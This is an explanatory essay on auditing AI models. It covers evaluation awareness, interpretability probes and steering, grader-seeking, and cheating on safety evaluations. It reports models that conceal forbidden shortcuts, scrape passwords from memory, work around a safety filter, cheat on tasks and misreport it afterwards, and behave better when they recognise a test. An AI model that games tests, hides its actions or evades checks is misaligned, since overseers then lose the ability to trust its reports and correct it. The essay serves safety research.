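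In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of the model did something they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, the model used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation question. It then tried to solve the problem independently, reasoning that its final answer should not be too accurate.

Anthropic had to decide whether such episodes came from carelessness, excessive persistence with a user's task or a hidden aim. SAE features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous, which counts against carelessness. In another episode, the model searched a running program's memory for passwords it needed to finish a task. Features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and security risks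 were active, which fits excessive persistence.

Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its users' tasks by unacceptable means, rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. Both the features and a large amount of behavioural testing supported this conclusion. Anthropic also changed the model's training with these incidents in mind and found no clear cover-ups by the final version. It released the model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of anything the features revealed.

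Anthropic also used features to search for problems that nobody had reported. Its researchers identified features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. A program then sampled conversations from training and flagged those in which one of these features was active enough to fall in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged conversations into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way but never trained the model directly on the features' activity. Doing so would have made the features weaker evidence, just as training on heatmaps makes heatmaps weaker evidence.

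A feature's name can still suggest more than the evidence supports. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a program, the model planned a way around it, and features for evasion and secrecy became active. But when a second method was used to translate the model's internal activity into sentences, they described the workaround as a legitimate way to do the task. Anthropic interprets the features as showing that the model was getting around a check, not that it considered this wrong. In other experiments, strengthening features for forbidden actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because it could also make the model more cautious. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was likewise aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. That claim depends on how well the labels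 describe what the features do.

The audit also missed problems. Because Mythos Preview was so capable, Anthropic kept it out of its own staff's programming tools until it had passed a 24-hour review, the first time the company had done this with a model. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it began using them internally. Its automated tests could not easily simulate long working sessions on networked computers, where the serious incidents happened.

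Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, treats the alignment assessment as one of four reasons to think its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. The other three are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, and the particular ways it trained the models. Anthropic does not use a formula to combine these reasons into a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he complains that its risk assessments still ultimately depend on "vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold.

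## What if a model can tell that it is being tested?

The audit of planted saboteurs did not cover a model that behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. Like the hospital's tag, the test is a cue that the model relies on and that disappears in deployment.

A developer can expose a model that relies on the tag by testing it at another hospital. That doesn't work for a model that responds to signs of a test, because the second test has those signs too. More tests give the same result, as they did when people kept questioning the horse Hans where he could see them.

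Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognizes 80% of the developer's tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The developer will measure misbehaviour in 2.8% of cases, but users will encounter it in about 9.6%. In general, let t be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and d the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it takes a task for a test, and m₀ its rate otherwise. If the tasks are alike in other ways, then

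rate in deployment − rate in testing = (t − d) × (m₀ − m₁).

The difference is zero if the model can't tell tests from real tasks, or if it behaves the same in both. If a newer version recognized 95% of the tests, the measured rate would fall from 2.8% to 1.45%, but users would see no improvement.

Three claims need separate evidence here: that a model can recognize a test, that it does so unprompted, and that it then behaves differently.

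### Recognizing a test

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, and most models overestimated how accurate their judgements were, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. This method can't show whether a model would have considered the question without being asked.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at the internal activity of six open models instead. From earlier research, they took 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the activity a in one layer. The average difference gives a direction:

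v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(real userᵢ) − a(evaluatorᵢ)].

A program can score any new prompt by how far the model's activity on that prompt points along v. At each model's best layer, this score separated real users' messages from the questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gets 0.5. At some other layers, it did worse than guessing.

The distinction was already present in two models before they were trained as assistants, which makes the finding less alarming. Benchmark questions read differently from what people type to a chatbot, and a network trained to predict text would probably register the difference whether or not it linked it to testing. Some tests may be especially easy to spot. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may readily identify current tests of deception as artificial.

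The six models rarely mentioned a test when they answered the honesty questions. A judge model found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score barely predicted which questions would prompt such a remark. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models the peak correlation was lower than the peak for random directions. Counting remarks may therefore measure something different from what probes measure.

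More capable models sometimes recognize tests unprompted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

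Counting remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Mythos showed test-aware behaviour that left no trace in its written reasoning. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

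### Whether behaviour changes

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the best comparison of evaluations with real use, found that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. This is the opposite of what people usually fear. The tasks were long, and at some point the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

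Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The differences between evaluation and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have respected in real use.

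OpenAI has started to track this difference. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also describes monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the company's concern that models give the answers evaluators expect. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that models can also misjudge what evaluators expect, so a poor score may be as misleading as a good one.

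A small outside experiment did find better behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
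|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because the sentence announces a test and also hints at what the test measures. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of tasks that made cheating tempting, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But in some of these runs it described its own code falsely, which at first made the grader's correct reports of cheating look like errors.

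Anthropic looks for such effects inside its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

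*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's results. A model that recognizes every test but behaves the same when it is not being tested would give no cause for concern.

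### Weakening the signal inside the model

Researchers can try to measure the effect by weakening a model's internal signal for "this is a test" and seeing whether it behaves worse. Pfungst's blinders hid the questioner from the horse, whereas this method leaves the scene unchanged and interferes with the model's response to it. In the version that Heidari and colleagues used, a program changes the activity at one layer while the model writes:

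a′ = a + α · m · v̂.

Here v̂ is the direction v scaled to length one, m is the typical size of the activity, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the activity towards "real user" and a negative one towards "evaluator".

Anthropic applied this kind of steering to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. When Anthropic weakened the signal, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so at least some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognizing the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses this result in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

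Anthropic later looked for a related signal that represents the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, weakening the grader signal changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

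If steering lowers a model's reward, the model may have been catering to the grader, or the steering may have made it worse at its tasks. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering can damage a model badly. At some settings, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers. Steering equally hard in random directions is a useful comparison, because general damage should appear there too.

The signal may also represent more than tests. Scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior are often strange and dramatic, so weakening the signal might make the model less cautious in general. The model could then misbehave more even if its good behavior had never depended on recognizing a test.

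Steering may also fail to stop a model from recognizing a test. Heidari and colleagues made models mention tests more by steering them towards "evaluator", which raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not reliably lower the score, though it was already close to zero. If a model represents the same information along several directions, it may still recognize the test after one of them is weakened. Good behaviour that continues after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave well in deployment.

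In an experiment that Hobbhahn describes, researchers also edited models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being evaluated increased covert behaviour, and inserting such remarks from other transcripts reduced it. This supports the steering result by a different method, but only for models whose written reasoning affects what they do.

### Giving the grader and the users different wishes

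A good score doesn't show whether a model serves its users or its grader. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, so taught copies of the same model that its users and its grader wanted different things, by training each copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. They call what a copy learns this way a belief, meaning that it affects the copy's behaviour as well as its answers to direct questions.

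They started with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, then

gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

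A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Changing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model could adopt the grader's style assuming that users liked it too. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership models in all four sets of coding tasks. For the model trained to please users, it gave the wrong answer on three of the four sets in tests that set users against the grader. The researchers attribute these errors more to how that model was trained than to the method.

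They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

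| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke far fewer promises in the second case, whereas a model that served OpenAI's leadership would have broken more. Another test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

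An ordinary honesty test of the late version in the second case would have shown that it kept its promise 91% of the time, but not that its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. The experiment tests the model's reasons because it changes only the documents and keeps the task the same. What a grader rewards is irrelevant to whether someone should keep a promise, so a model that is honest for the right reasons should behave the same in both cases.

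Teaching the preferences through documents also makes the model less likely to recognize the experiment. When a prompt set the grader's wishes against users' wishes, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users.

One weakness of the method is that the copies did not always recall the documents during a task. The documents may also have favoured one side in ways that nobody noticed. The results come from unreleased versions of o3 on a narrow range of tasks, so they show that training can produce this dependence but do not establish how common it is in released models.

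### Cheating on tests

Models also misbehave in settings that are plainly exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. In July 2026, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope.

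An automated monitor looked for cheating in each model's reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. A configuration error made one task impossible, and a model attempting it was so persistent that it triggered a security alert at AISI.

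When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes this as most models refusing to admit any wrongdoing. AISI more carefully notes that models often described the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

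AISI did not measure whether the models recognized these tasks as tests. But because the tasks are so artificial, the results suggest that recognizing a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model might treat finding the string as the only goal, much as OpenAI's models sometimes misjudged the purpose of an evaluation.

By December, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). This may be a real improvement, but the measured cheating rate would also fall if models had only become better at recognizing tests for cheating. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% suggests that this effect can be large.

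### Testing on real conversations

Developers can avoid much of the problem by taking their test cases from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers had a new model continue recent conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. The new model suspected a test about as often as models do in real use. This makes t and d in the earlier formula nearly equal, so the difference between testing and deployment should be small even if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

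Models sometimes suspect they are being tested even in real use. A commenter on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* points out that this happens when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. A realistic test therefore has to make a model suspicious as often as real use does.

Past conversations contain few opportunities for serious sabotage, and a new model may receive tasks that nobody would have given to an earlier one. Developers still have to invent test cases for these situations, and they can't easily check whether those cases are realistic. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even a probe for evaluation awareness has to be validated on deployment data, which doesn't exist before the model is deployed.
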